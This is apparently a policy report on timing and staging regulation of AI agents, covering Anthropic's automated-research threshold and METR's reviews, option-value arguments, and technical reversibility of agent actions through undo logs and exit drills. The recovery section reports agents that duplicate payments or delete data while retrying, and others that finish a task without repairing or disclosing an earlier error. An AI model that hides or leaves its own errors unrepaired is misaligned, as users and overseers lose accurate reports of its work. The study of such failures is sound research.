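A regulator can also make a trigger fire early by basing it on a forecast. If the odds of adoption double every six months, "act when adoption reaches 9.7%" and "act when we expect adoption to reach 30% within 12 months" fire at the same time. But if the doubling time fell to three months, the forecast rule would fire at 2.6% adoption, while the fixed threshold would still fire at 9.7%, which would be too late.

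Anthropic has applied this idea to its own research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company is concerned that such automation could speed up progress so much that other dangers, including help with making weapons, would develop very quickly.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Or the company might "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without one. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even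 more if the trend continues.

Doubling here means making two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, for a ninefold gain altogether. Two years of this compounds to 81-fold, so the doubled rate is 81-fold in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that this wording matters because Anthropic describes much of its evidence as coming from lagging indicators. By the time a trend in test scores shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the tested models is already over.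 On 2 November, the company had acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

The observed evidence was also too close to the early warning threshold to show whether Anthropic's models had crossed it. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found it plausible that they had already done so by 15 July. According to Zinner, the public risk report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

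By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. A trigger that required proof of a doubling might have had to wait until someone could narrow that range, while AI kept contributing to the research.

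It is hard to say whether Anthropic's trigger fired early. If progress had not yet doubled by 10 November, the decision came before the event, as the policy intends, but if the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it came almost four months late. The policy allows Anthropic to act on a forecast, which helps only if someone makes the forecast in time.

Outsiders cannot check the forecast either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and said this was to avoid helping other developers speed up. Zinner notes that METR could not share some material, including forecasts for future models. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic chose to declare the threshold met, but a company that wanted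 to avoid the response could have forecast slower progress, and the public would have had little basis to object.

Anthropic had settled only part of its response when the trigger fired. The policy lists ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development with AI searching them for problems, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and reports reviewed by an outside expert. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The measures Anthropic lists for itself mainly add security and scrutiny, so they would do little damage if the forecast proved wrong. A forecast is a weaker basis for a measure that would stop a company's work, because an error would do more damage.

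A regulator could reduce discretion by publishing the forecasting formula in advance. For example, the formula could assume that the odds of adoption will keep growing as fast as they did between the last two surveys. If adoption rose from 3% to 8% in six months, the odds grew by a factor of 2.8. Over the next 12 months they would grow by that factor twice, taking adoption to 41%. If the limit were 30%, the trigger would fire at 8% adoption, while a fixed trigger at 9.7% would not.

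Such a formula is sensitive to small errors. If the true figure in the first survey had been 4% instead of 3%, the forecast would be about 27%, and the trigger would not fire. A regulator could steady the estimate by using longer series or several surveys, but it would then react more slowly when growth did speed up. Forecasts that rely on confidential data need a different check. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators inside the company access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could compare each forecast with what later happened.

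The company also suggests that a staged response may be sensible, with additional thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and that trigger less demanding actions.

### How likely a risk must be

An early trigger fires on weak evidence, so its designers must decide how likely a risk has to be before holding back is worthwhile. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in 1974 for projects that can't be undone, such as developing a wilderness, in Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has a benefit beyond its present value, because it lets them decide later with better information. This extra benefit, the *option value* of waiting, exists even for someone who isn't averse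 to risk and only wants the best result on average.

In a made-up example, a firm can integrate agents widely now, or use them in a limited way for a year while it learns whether a suspected risk is real. The limited approach gives up 4 units of benefit. If the risk is real, the firm will have to remove the agents, which costs 40 units after wide integration and 5 after limited integration. If the risk is not real, the firm can integrate them widely after the year.

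If *p* is the probability that the risk is real, the expected costs are

- wide integration: 40*p*
- limited integration: 4 + 5*p*

Limited integration is cheaper when 4 + 5*p* is less than 40*p*, which is true when *p* is above 4/35, or about 11%. At a probability of 20%, the expected cost is 8 for wide integration and 5 for limited integration, so the firm should limit integration even though the risk is probably not real.

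The gain comes entirely from what the firm learns. If the firm learned nothing during the year and then integrated agents widely anyway, it would face the same expected removal cost of 8 and would also have given up 4 units of benefit. The total cost of 12 is worse than that of integrating widely from the start. A pause is therefore much more useful if somebody has planned what to measure during it.

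The 11% bar is far below what most people would call confirmation, and it means accepting many false alarms. But a firm that waited until it was 95% sure of the risk would be applying a standard suited to scientific findings to a decision where missing a real risk does much more harm than a false alarm.

If removal is cheaper, the risk must be more likely to justify holding back. If the firm could undo wide integration for 15 units instead of 40, the expected cost would be 15*p* for integrating widely and 4 + 5*p* for holding back, so holding back would cost less only if the risk were more than 40% likely. If the firm could undo wide integration for 9 units or less, holding back would never cost less, even if the risk were certain.

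A trigger can therefore fire later if agents are easier to remove. In the timing rule, easier removal raises *A*, the highest share at which removal is still acceptable. If better fallbacks raised *A* from 30% to 60%, then with six-month doubling and a 12-month delay, the trigger could move from 9.7% to 27%. With *A* still at 30%, a regulator would have to cut the total delay from 12 months to about five weeks to set the trigger at 27%.

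Several of the example's assumptions favour one answer or the other. It leaves out the harm that agents do before the firm removes them. If wide integration would cause 10 more units of harm than limited integration when the risk is real, the bar falls from 11% to 9%. The example also assumes that the firm loses only one year's extra benefit by waiting. If a competitor would take some of its customers permanently, the loss might be 10 units instead of 4, and the bar would rise to 29%.

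A firm has less reason to hold back if others bear part of the cost of removing agents. Suppose removing widely integrated agents costs 40 units, and the firm bears half while its customers bear the rest through delays and lost service. Counting only its own costs, the firm would hold back if the risk were more than 27% likely, but counting everyone's costs, the threshold is still 11%. If the probability is 20%, a well-run firm will go ahead even though holding back would be better overall. Better information would not change the firm's incentives, which is a reason for regulators to set some triggers themselves.

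The most important assumption is that limited use reveals the risk as well as wide use would. If a year of limited use revealed a real risk only half the time, the firm would sometimes wrongly conclude that agents were safe, integrate them widely and pay the full 40 units later. The threshold for holding back would then double to about 23%. The assumption is reasonable for an agent with excessive permissions, which can delete a database in a small trial as easily as in a large deployment. It is weakest for failures that occur only when many organisations' agents interact.

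## Objections to acting early, and the replies

### Restraint can prolong ignorance

Holding back is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime, and limited use may not reveal what wide use would. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses this point to argue for adopting AI faster. In its model, people discover harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, adopting it at a tenth of full scale gives them a 10% chance of finding out, while full adoption makes discovery certain.

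Suppose, with made-up numbers, that full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods, but also does damage of 4 in each period if AI is harmful. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the probability of harm was below 25%. If people can learn from the first period and then abandon AI, full adoption is worthwhile at any probability up to 40%, because the knowledge justifies an expected loss in the first period. If they can learn but can't abandon AI, starting with full adoption is best only up to a probability of about 14%. At 20%, it is best to start at two-thirds of full scale.

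Gans's case for speed is therefore strongest for agents that firms can easily remove, whereas the control dilemma concerns agents that are hard to remove. In the model, every period without visible harm also counts as evidence of safety. That inference is reasonable for harms like deleted databases, but not for loss of skill, which can go unnoticed for years.

The objection still weakens the earlier option-value argument for limiting integration. The less a limited trial can reveal, the more likely a risk must be for the trial to be worthwhile.

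In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption instead. Gans traces the disagreement to their assumption that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. That assumption fits risks such as excessive permissions, which researchers can find in a laboratory given time. It fits less well for failures that arise among many organisations' agents, because restraint can prolong ignorance of them. Gans does not recommend rushing ahead, however. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

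### False alarms and lost benefits

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that promotes free markets, objects to restricting a technology before it has done harm. In testimony to the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he argued that European rules treat innovators as "guilty until proven innocent", and that the United States succeeded by letting people try things first. Paperwork also favours large companies, which can afford it, over start-ups.

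Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s, Congress chose not to solve every hypothetical problem in advance, and by 2022 the digital economy accounted for 10% of US output and 8.9 million jobs, according to *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025). Early restrictions may also do harm that nobody sees. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for holding back nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

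Nuclear power supports this objection particularly well. Parson counts it as a success for strict precaution, but also cites an estimate that pollution from US coal plants caused 13,200 deaths in 2010. If strict rules kept reactors from replacing coal plants, those rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

Thierer proposes a "learning period moratorium", a temporary ban on certain new AI rules, while existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls continue to apply. But those laws work best when a victim can identify the harm and whoever caused it, which is often difficult with agents. Companies also have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage AI's risks in the way best for society.

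The internet's success does not settle the matter either, because nobody knows how it would have grown under a few mild precautions. The moratorium could also run into the control dilemma, because firms might come to depend on agents during the learning period. Lawmakers would then know more at the end of it but find it harder to act.

A delay may also harm firms less than it seems. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to adopt AI and finds that rapid progress gives the firm a reason to postpone commitments it can't undo, because a system built around today's models may soon be outdated. A rule that slowed deep integration but allowed pilots would sometimes require what a careful firm would do anyway.

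Thierer's objection remains strong against expensive responses to weak evidence, especially when small firms would have to pay for them. It is much weaker against reporting requirements, and his testimony accepts that Congress might need new "light-touch" federal rules, possibly including some on transparency.

### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society has more time than the dilemma suggests. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades because organisations change slowly, even if methods improve quickly. In August 2024, for example, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5%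 of working hours.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, it barely showed in productivity statistics. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of them started without waiting for their institutions to decide.

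Both sides can be right, because using AI is different from reorganising work around it. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot can stop tomorrow, but a hospital that has reorganised its wards around agents can't. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, redesigning work is the slow part of adoption. It is also the part that makes a technology hard to remove. If it takes decades, regulators have that long before most firms depend on agents.

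The evidence from 2026 is mixed. No more than a fifth of US businesses reported using AI of any kind, and Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard look at India* (2025) describes many projects that stalled because organisations added AI to existing workflows without adapting themselves. But coding agents have spread much faster, at Stripe and among projects on GitHub. An economy-wide average can look reassuring while coding or finance is already becoming dependent on AI. Growth is also easy to underestimate. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

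The slowness of organisations can also be a problem, because a firm that needs years to reorganise around agents may need years to stop relying on them. Some of the slowness also comes from early control. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute cautious adoption in high-risk fields partly to regulation, such as the US rules on medical devices, so slow adoption in those fields is a poor argument against such rules.

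They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes, to restrictions on who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience includes early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. It can also include new rules once a danger is clear, such as the trading "circuit breakers" introduced after the 2010 flash crash.

Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), concedes that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. It also admits that US policy on resilience has been "underwhelming", since resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to fund it. Anyone who relies on resilience may therefore be depending on defences that nobody has built.

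The same essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification:

- it restricts activity because of harm that people only anticipate
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses the normal process of government

An early limit on agents' permissions shows the first sign, but it need not show the others if it applies to the firms that run the agents and a legislature approves it in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting access to AI models therefore applies only partly to rules on what firms let agents do.

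### Late control of cars and CFCs

Late control has often worked. Scientists discovered in the 1950s that car exhaust was causing the smog in Los Angeles, and in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, could destroy the ozone layer. People were already using cars and CFCs on a huge scale. Industries threatened by regulation had a reason to dispute the science, which was new and uncertain. Control was slow and contentious, but governments achieved it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts.

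Parson's explanation implies that control can become less expensive over time. As arguments over a risk continue, researchers improve the remedies and companies demonstrate them, which makes it easier to show that control is affordable. Dependence on the technology raises the cost of control, but the cost still falls if the remedies improve fast enough. Tools that restrict agents' permissions or check their actions could become cheaper in this way.

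But people did not have to give up driving to reduce smog, because manufacturers could make cleaner cars. Industry likewise developed alternatives to CFCs. These changes are more like replacing a faulty agent with a safer one than returning its work to people. They are weak evidence that a society can easily withdraw a technology it depends on when no substitute exists.

Late control also works only if damage stays gradual and reversible until controls are in place, or, in Parson's words, if nature is "sufficiently forgiving". Some agent failures meet this condition, such as deleting a database that a firm can restore from a backup. But a firm can't make leaked medical records private again, and a chain reaction among many firms' agents might do most of its damage in an afternoon. A regulator can reasonably wait for more evidence about the first kind of failure, but waiting on the other two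 risks harm that it can't reverse or stop in time.

### Restrictions that grow or push use elsewhere

Restrictions can become entrenched too. Officials build careers on running them, and established companies that have learned to comply may welcome them as a barrier to newcomers. Temporary measures can also become permanent. One of Thierer's own examples, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, began in 1998 as a temporary limit on taxes on internet access and online commerce, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. That law restrained governments, not companies, but a temporary restriction on agents could also become permanent.

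A mild measure recently grew quickly in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for government review, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that it also built the "scaffolding" for a compulsory system.

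Ten days later, the government used export controls to block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first such measure against specific AI models. By 26 June, OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

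The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result de facto licensing, carried out in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) similarly described how a supposedly voluntary process led to export controls. Their agreement despite different politics suggests that the concern is not only partisan. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* adds that officials could use a security review system for other purposes, such as pressuring developers over lawful content.

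These events show a restriction spreading, but they don't show that it can't be removed. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back US restrictions on encryption software.

If one country restricts AI, users may also switch to models from another. After the Fable 5 order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported, and Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models, which they can run themselves. The advertisements show that rivals saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many customers switched.

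A rule on how firms use agents is less exposed to this problem than a rule on who may supply them. If Britain required its banks to have a person approve large payments made by agents, the rule would apply whether the agent came from California or Tokyo. But some of the banks' business could still move to countries without the rule, and a British regulator acting alone could do little about that.

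### Responding in stages

Many of these objections are to taking costly action on weak evidence, which a staged response is meant to avoid. The table uses invented thresholds to show how a staged response might work for agents that can send money.

| Stage | Evidence needed to start | What firms must do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Researchers demonstrate a hazard | Report how many agents can send money, and any payments that go wrong | Lapses after two years unless renewed |
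| Limits | Ten firms confirm losses, or the number of such agents doubles in six months | Have a person approve payments above £1,000, and connect new agents only up to a quota | Lapses after six months unless renewed; the limits loosen if agents make fewer errors than staff |
| Withdrawal | Serious losses continue despite the limits | Return payments to people or ordinary software after a notice period | Ends when agents pass a published test |

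If a measure has an expiry date, the regulator must show that it is still needed. Expiry dates can also encourage firms to wait, as some federal staff did when they expected the order against Claude to be reversed. In this example, withdrawal therefore ends when agents meet a condition rather than on a set date, so firms gain nothing by waiting.

The quota on new agents has some theoretical support. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that knows more than its regulator but bears too little of the harm, or captures too much of the gain, from expanding a technology. People learn both from using the technology and from the passage of time. In this model, the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator only needs to limit growth because the firm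 is more eager to expand than society is, so if the firm chooses to stay below the cap, society benefits too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, under their assumptions, this is the only rule of its kind that the regulator would still want to follow later. Firms that expect a regulator to back down have less reason to prepare. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result, in which quotas tighten or loosen depending on what the regulator learns. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes that growth is irreversible, so their cap can only slow or stop it. The result supports limits on new agents but offers no guidance on withdrawing existing ones. The regulator must also measure how far the technology has spread, which is difficult when survey data are months old.

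Staging deals best with Thierer's complaint about false alarms. If the demonstrated hazard turns out to be harmless in practice, firms have lost only the time they spent on reports, and the smallest firms could be exempt from reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend reporting, among other measures. Staging would appeal less to someone who expects officials to misuse any power they receive, because each stage prepares the way for a stricter one.

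Staging only partly answers Gans. Use continues under the limits, so people go on learning, but a failure that takes at least 50,000 agents to occur can't appear while the quota caps the number at 20,000. Raising the quota gradually gives the regulator a better chance of noticing trouble while it is small, but only if the failure gives some warning before it becomes severe.

Sudden harm is a problem for staged regulation, as it is for late control. If a fault empties thousands of accounts in a day, a regulator has no time to move from requiring reports to imposing limits, so it would also need an emergency power to skip stages. Staging also does not stop firms from moving abroad, although its early measures give them little reason to move.

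### Parson's proposal and its democratic cost

Parson would go further and adopt broad controls before anyone knows exactly what to control. Officials would examine speculative risks without demanding as much proof as scientists normally expect. For example, they would ask how people might want to use a new capability. Controls could include restrictions on particular uses or even on research. Some controls would be mistaken, so regulators would need the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learned more.

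That flexibility requires a legislature to delegate more power to technical experts, including some power to decide which technologies and uses the rules cover. Parson acknowledges that this would shift authority from democratic to technocratic processes and raise questions about how companies could challenge decisions and who would hold the regulator accountable. In the payments example, officials might decide what counts as an agent, whether ten firms have confirmed losses, and when agents have become safe enough to loosen the limits. Voters would have no direct say in these decisions, each of which could cause people to lose their jobs or savings.

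A legislature could keep more control by writing the stages, the evidence each one requires and the expiry dates into law, leaving officials to judge only whether the evidence meets the standard. It could also require a vote before any withdrawal, but that would delay the response, perhaps by months, when the evidence of harm is strongest. Legislators could avoid the delay by approving the conditions for withdrawal in advance, but they would then have to choose those conditions when they know least about the harm.

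## How agent integrations can be kept reversible

Even if a legislature approves a withdrawal of agents in advance, firms' ability to carry it out depends partly on what they need to reverse.

| Level | What people reverse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One thing an agent did | A travel agency cancels a hotel that its agent booked |
| Integration | One organisation's use of an agent for a task | The agency's staff go back to booking trips themselves |
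| Sector | A whole industry's use of a kind of agent | Every travel agency stops using booking agents, and customers can still book holidays |

Reversibility at one level doesn't guarantee it at another. A shop may be able to reverse every refund its agent pays but have nobody left who can process refunds. A charity could immediately go back to writing its own newsletters, but it couldn't recall the one in which its agent published donors' addresses. If 50 insurers each plan to replace their claims agents with workers from the same temp agency, any one plan might work, but the agency couldn't staff all 50 at once.

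### Undoing a task step by step

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that books a holiday. It reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Suppose the agent also begins by updating the customer's file on the travel agency's own computers, and that the car reservation fails after the flight and hotel have gone through. Software designed to reverse the task would treat each step differently:

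1. Before the agent changes the customer's file, the software saves the old version in an *undo log*. After the failure, it puts the old version back.
2. The flight is a refundable hold on the airline's computers, which the agency can't restore from a saved copy. The software has to send a *compensating action*, a new request that cancels the effect of the first.
3. The software cancels the hotel in the same way, but the hotel keeps a cancellation fee.
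4. Nobody can unsend the email, so the software uses a *staged commit*, which means holding the email in a queue until every other step has succeeded. When the car reservation fails, it deletes the email.

The order of cancellation matters too. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that reads a log of completed actions and first cancels those that depend on others. If the agent had booked an airport transfer to meet the flight, the software would cancel the transfer before the flight.

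None of this helps if every step succeeds but the agent has booked the wrong week. A *limit on damage*, such as a rule that blocks any booking above £2,000, caps the cost of such a mistake.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this approach in *GoEX*. They argued that an agent can act first as long as people can undo the action or limit the damage, because people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the agent's code beforehand. In their example, an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. A saved copy would be enough to restore a deleted email, but sending is final, so a cautious user might let the assistant read emails but not send them. Patil and colleagues also warned that keeping many old versions takes a lot of memory and computing power, and suggested saving only at chosen points.

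Undo features in current products have gaps. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every prompt. According to Anthropic, returning to a checkpoint restores files that Claude changed with its editing tools, but not files it changed by running shell commands, and usually not edits made by helper agents. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's checkpoints about 30 days after the last save. A user who discovers a mistake after six weeks needs a separate record, such as a version control system.

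### How often recovery works

Mohammadi and colleagues tested their software, Atomix, on simulated customer service tasks in which each of the agent's tool calls had a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicate or unfinished changes. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, while six other set-ups scored between 0% and 7%.

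The methods differed much more on emails. In 500 trials in which the email should not have gone out, Atomix released none, while restarting from a checkpoint released 200 and compensating actions alone released 400. When the researchers gave the email tool the wrong label, Atomix released 300. A staged commit therefore works only if someone has correctly identified which actions are irreversible.

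*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar system reversed local changes in about 4 milliseconds and passed all 15 checks on whether the task could resume. But the system can't take back messages or requests to outside services once it has released them.

These systems use fixed software to reverse mistakes, and agents that have to repair mistakes themselves do worse. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, then had 12 models take over just after each error. To recover fully, a model had to correct the error, finish the task and, if the task involved a user, tell the user about the error. The best model did this in 16% of cases without help and 27% with instructions for the repair. Fifteen of the errors were impossible to fix, and the researchers couldn't establish whether another 57 could be fixed.

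Agents often finished the task without repairing the damage. In one set of tasks, 40 of 84 successful attempts left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments. But with repair instructions, GPT-6.1-sol, a strong recent model, recovered from 13 of 18 fixable errors in another set, so these rates could improve quickly.

*When to Intervene* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that agents corrected a substantial share of their errors without help, typically within about two steps. The two results are compatible because Dokme and colleagues included only errors that had changed something and still needed repair. That excludes errors such as a mistyped search, which an agent can fix by searching again.

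Trying again can also make things worse. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated cases where a service carried out a request but its confirmation was lost. Two small models normally completed 84% of trials, but with the confirmation lost, they recovered in only 47% of the trials they would otherwise have completed. When the software repeated the request, it produced a duplicate in 53% of trials, for example by charging a subscriber twice.

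A common remedy for duplicate requests is to attach an identifier to each request so that the service can recognise and ignore a repeat. This prevented every duplicate on the three services that supported it, but six of the other nine had no protection against repeats. A firm that uses agents can't add this protection alone, because the outside service has to recognise the identifier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises retrying only if there is evidence that the first request failed, if a repeat would do no harm, or if the service discards duplicates.

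Sah and colleagues caused failures deliberately, but *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found similar harm after failures that arose naturally in simulated apps. When an agent's code failed partway through its changes, the agent's attempt to continue did further harm in about a quarter of cases. Two thirds of the harmful attempts duplicated something, while the rest deleted data or made new mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 agents that did harm had repaired it by the end of the task. Nearly all the cases came from one shopping app, and many involved older models, so the rate may differ for other apps and newer models.

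### Stopping an agent does not reverse its actions

An emergency stop prevents an agent from acting further but doesn't undo what it has already done. If the travel agency had switched off its agent just after the hotel reservation, the customer would have had a flight and a hotel but no car, and might not have known that the booking was incomplete. Whoever stops an agent therefore needs a list of its unfinished tasks, and people to complete or cancel them.

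Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking medical records, because a patient can't change a diagnosis the way a firm can change a leaked password. Physical injury is also irreversible, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests prevention or compensation for it instead of rollback. Irreversible actions made up under 1% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled, but one of them can do more harm than thousands of reversible mistakes.

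When people can't restore the earlier state, they can still look for a safe one. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery this way and finds that how people prefer to recover varies with the situation. After a leak, for instance, one customer might want an immediate warning and another might want the firm to secure the account first.

Restoring an agent's old settings doesn't reverse the actions it has already taken. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) studied automatic changes to the instructions of a simulated airline's agent. Putting back a saved copy of the old instructions restored the agent's earlier behaviour, but generating a new edit to reverse the change did not. While in use, the changed instructions altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, some for the better and some for the worse, and restoring the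 old instructions could not undo those outcomes.

### Keeping the old way of working

Wang and Qi's result supports keeping the old version of anything an automatic change might replace. The same applies to a firm's processes, but this costs more because the firm also has to keep people who can run the old process.

To prepare for vendor exit, a firm can keep its prompts, tests and agent memory in files it controls, and regularly run the tests on a second supplier's model. The firm would still have to adapt the prompts, but portable files make switching faster. Agent memory written in plain language can also help with agent exit. For example, staff who take over invoicing could read that a certain client wants its invoices on the first Monday of the month.

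A firm can set an agent's permissions to expire, so that its access to the payments system, for example, ends after 90 days unless a manager renews it. The firm then has to decide to keep the agent, whereas normally it would have to decide to remove it. Renewals could easily become a formality, so the firm might allow them only if staff have recently shown that they can do the work without the agent. It would also need a warning before each expiry, because a forgotten renewal could stop wages from being paid.

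Staff need practice with ordinary cases as well as difficult ones. If the agent handles everything routine and passes the exceptions to staff, they may stay good at exceptions but lose the speed needed to handle the full volume. A firm can prevent this by having each person on a reserve team process some routine cases from start to finish every month.

A fallback, such as an old refund system, also needs security updates and current data. If customers' new bank details exist only in the agent's system, the old system could send refunds to closed accounts.

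### An exit drill and its pass mark

In an exit drill, a firm measures its exit time by temporarily switching off an agent.

As an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 400 refunds a day. The retailer promises customers their money within five working days, and its regulator could order it to stop using the agent with ten working days' notice. Before the drill, the retailer sets a pass mark with three conditions:

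- Staff clear the backlog and keep up with new refunds within ten working days.
- No customer waits more than five working days.
- No more than 2% of refunds contain an error.

A manager then switches off the agent and calls in 20 reserve staff, who normally do other jobs.

| Working day | Refunds processed | Backlog at end of day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 280 | 320 |
| 3 | 360 | 360 |
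| 4 | 440 | 320 |
| 5 | 520 | 200 |
| 6 | 520 | 80 |
| 7 | 480 | 0 |

The staff clear the backlog in seven working days, and if they handle the oldest refunds first, no customer waits more than about a day. But a check finds errors in 3% of the refunds, so the retailer fails the drill. Because the work is not yet acceptable, the retailer's exit time is longer than seven days. It could train the staff on the refunds they got wrong and repeat the drill.

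A second drill should switch off other agents at the same time, in case they rely on the same fallback. If the same 20 people also had to answer 300 complaints a day, each taking as long as a refund, the backlog would grow by at least 180 cases a day.

Drills have limits. Staff who know the date can prepare for it, and a drill in a quiet month may reveal little about December. A one-week drill also can't show whether staff could keep up the pace for a year. The retailer should be ready to switch the agent back on if the drill goes badly, since its customers did not agree to take part.

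Drill results would also help regulators. If most firms in an industry need three weeks to stop using an agent and a few need six months, a regulator can set a notice period for the majority and deal with the others separately. Without drills, the regulator has to rely on the firms' own estimates, and firms that dislike a restriction have a reason to exaggerate how long they need.

### What the law already requires

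The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Under Article 28(8), a firm must be able to leave the contract for such a service without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also plan how to move the service to another provider or bring it in-house.

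These provisions do not single out AI agents, but they would normally cover an agent that a bank buys as a service for a critical function. They mainly ensure that the bank can leave its vendor. The bank could meet this duty by bringing the service in-house and running a similar agent on its own computers, without finding out whether people can still do the work. The provisions would probably not cover an agent that the bank builds and runs without outside suppliers.

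Article 42 of DORA also lets authorities, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a service from a critical technology supplier that has not dealt with identified risks. Authorities must consider whether the suspension would endanger a firm's operations, and must give firms the time they need to carry out their exit plans. Poorly prepared firms can therefore lengthen the response lag.

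The EU Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, the Act covers software services as well as computing infrastructure, and most of its provisions have applied since 12 September 2025. It therefore probably covers agents sold as cloud services.

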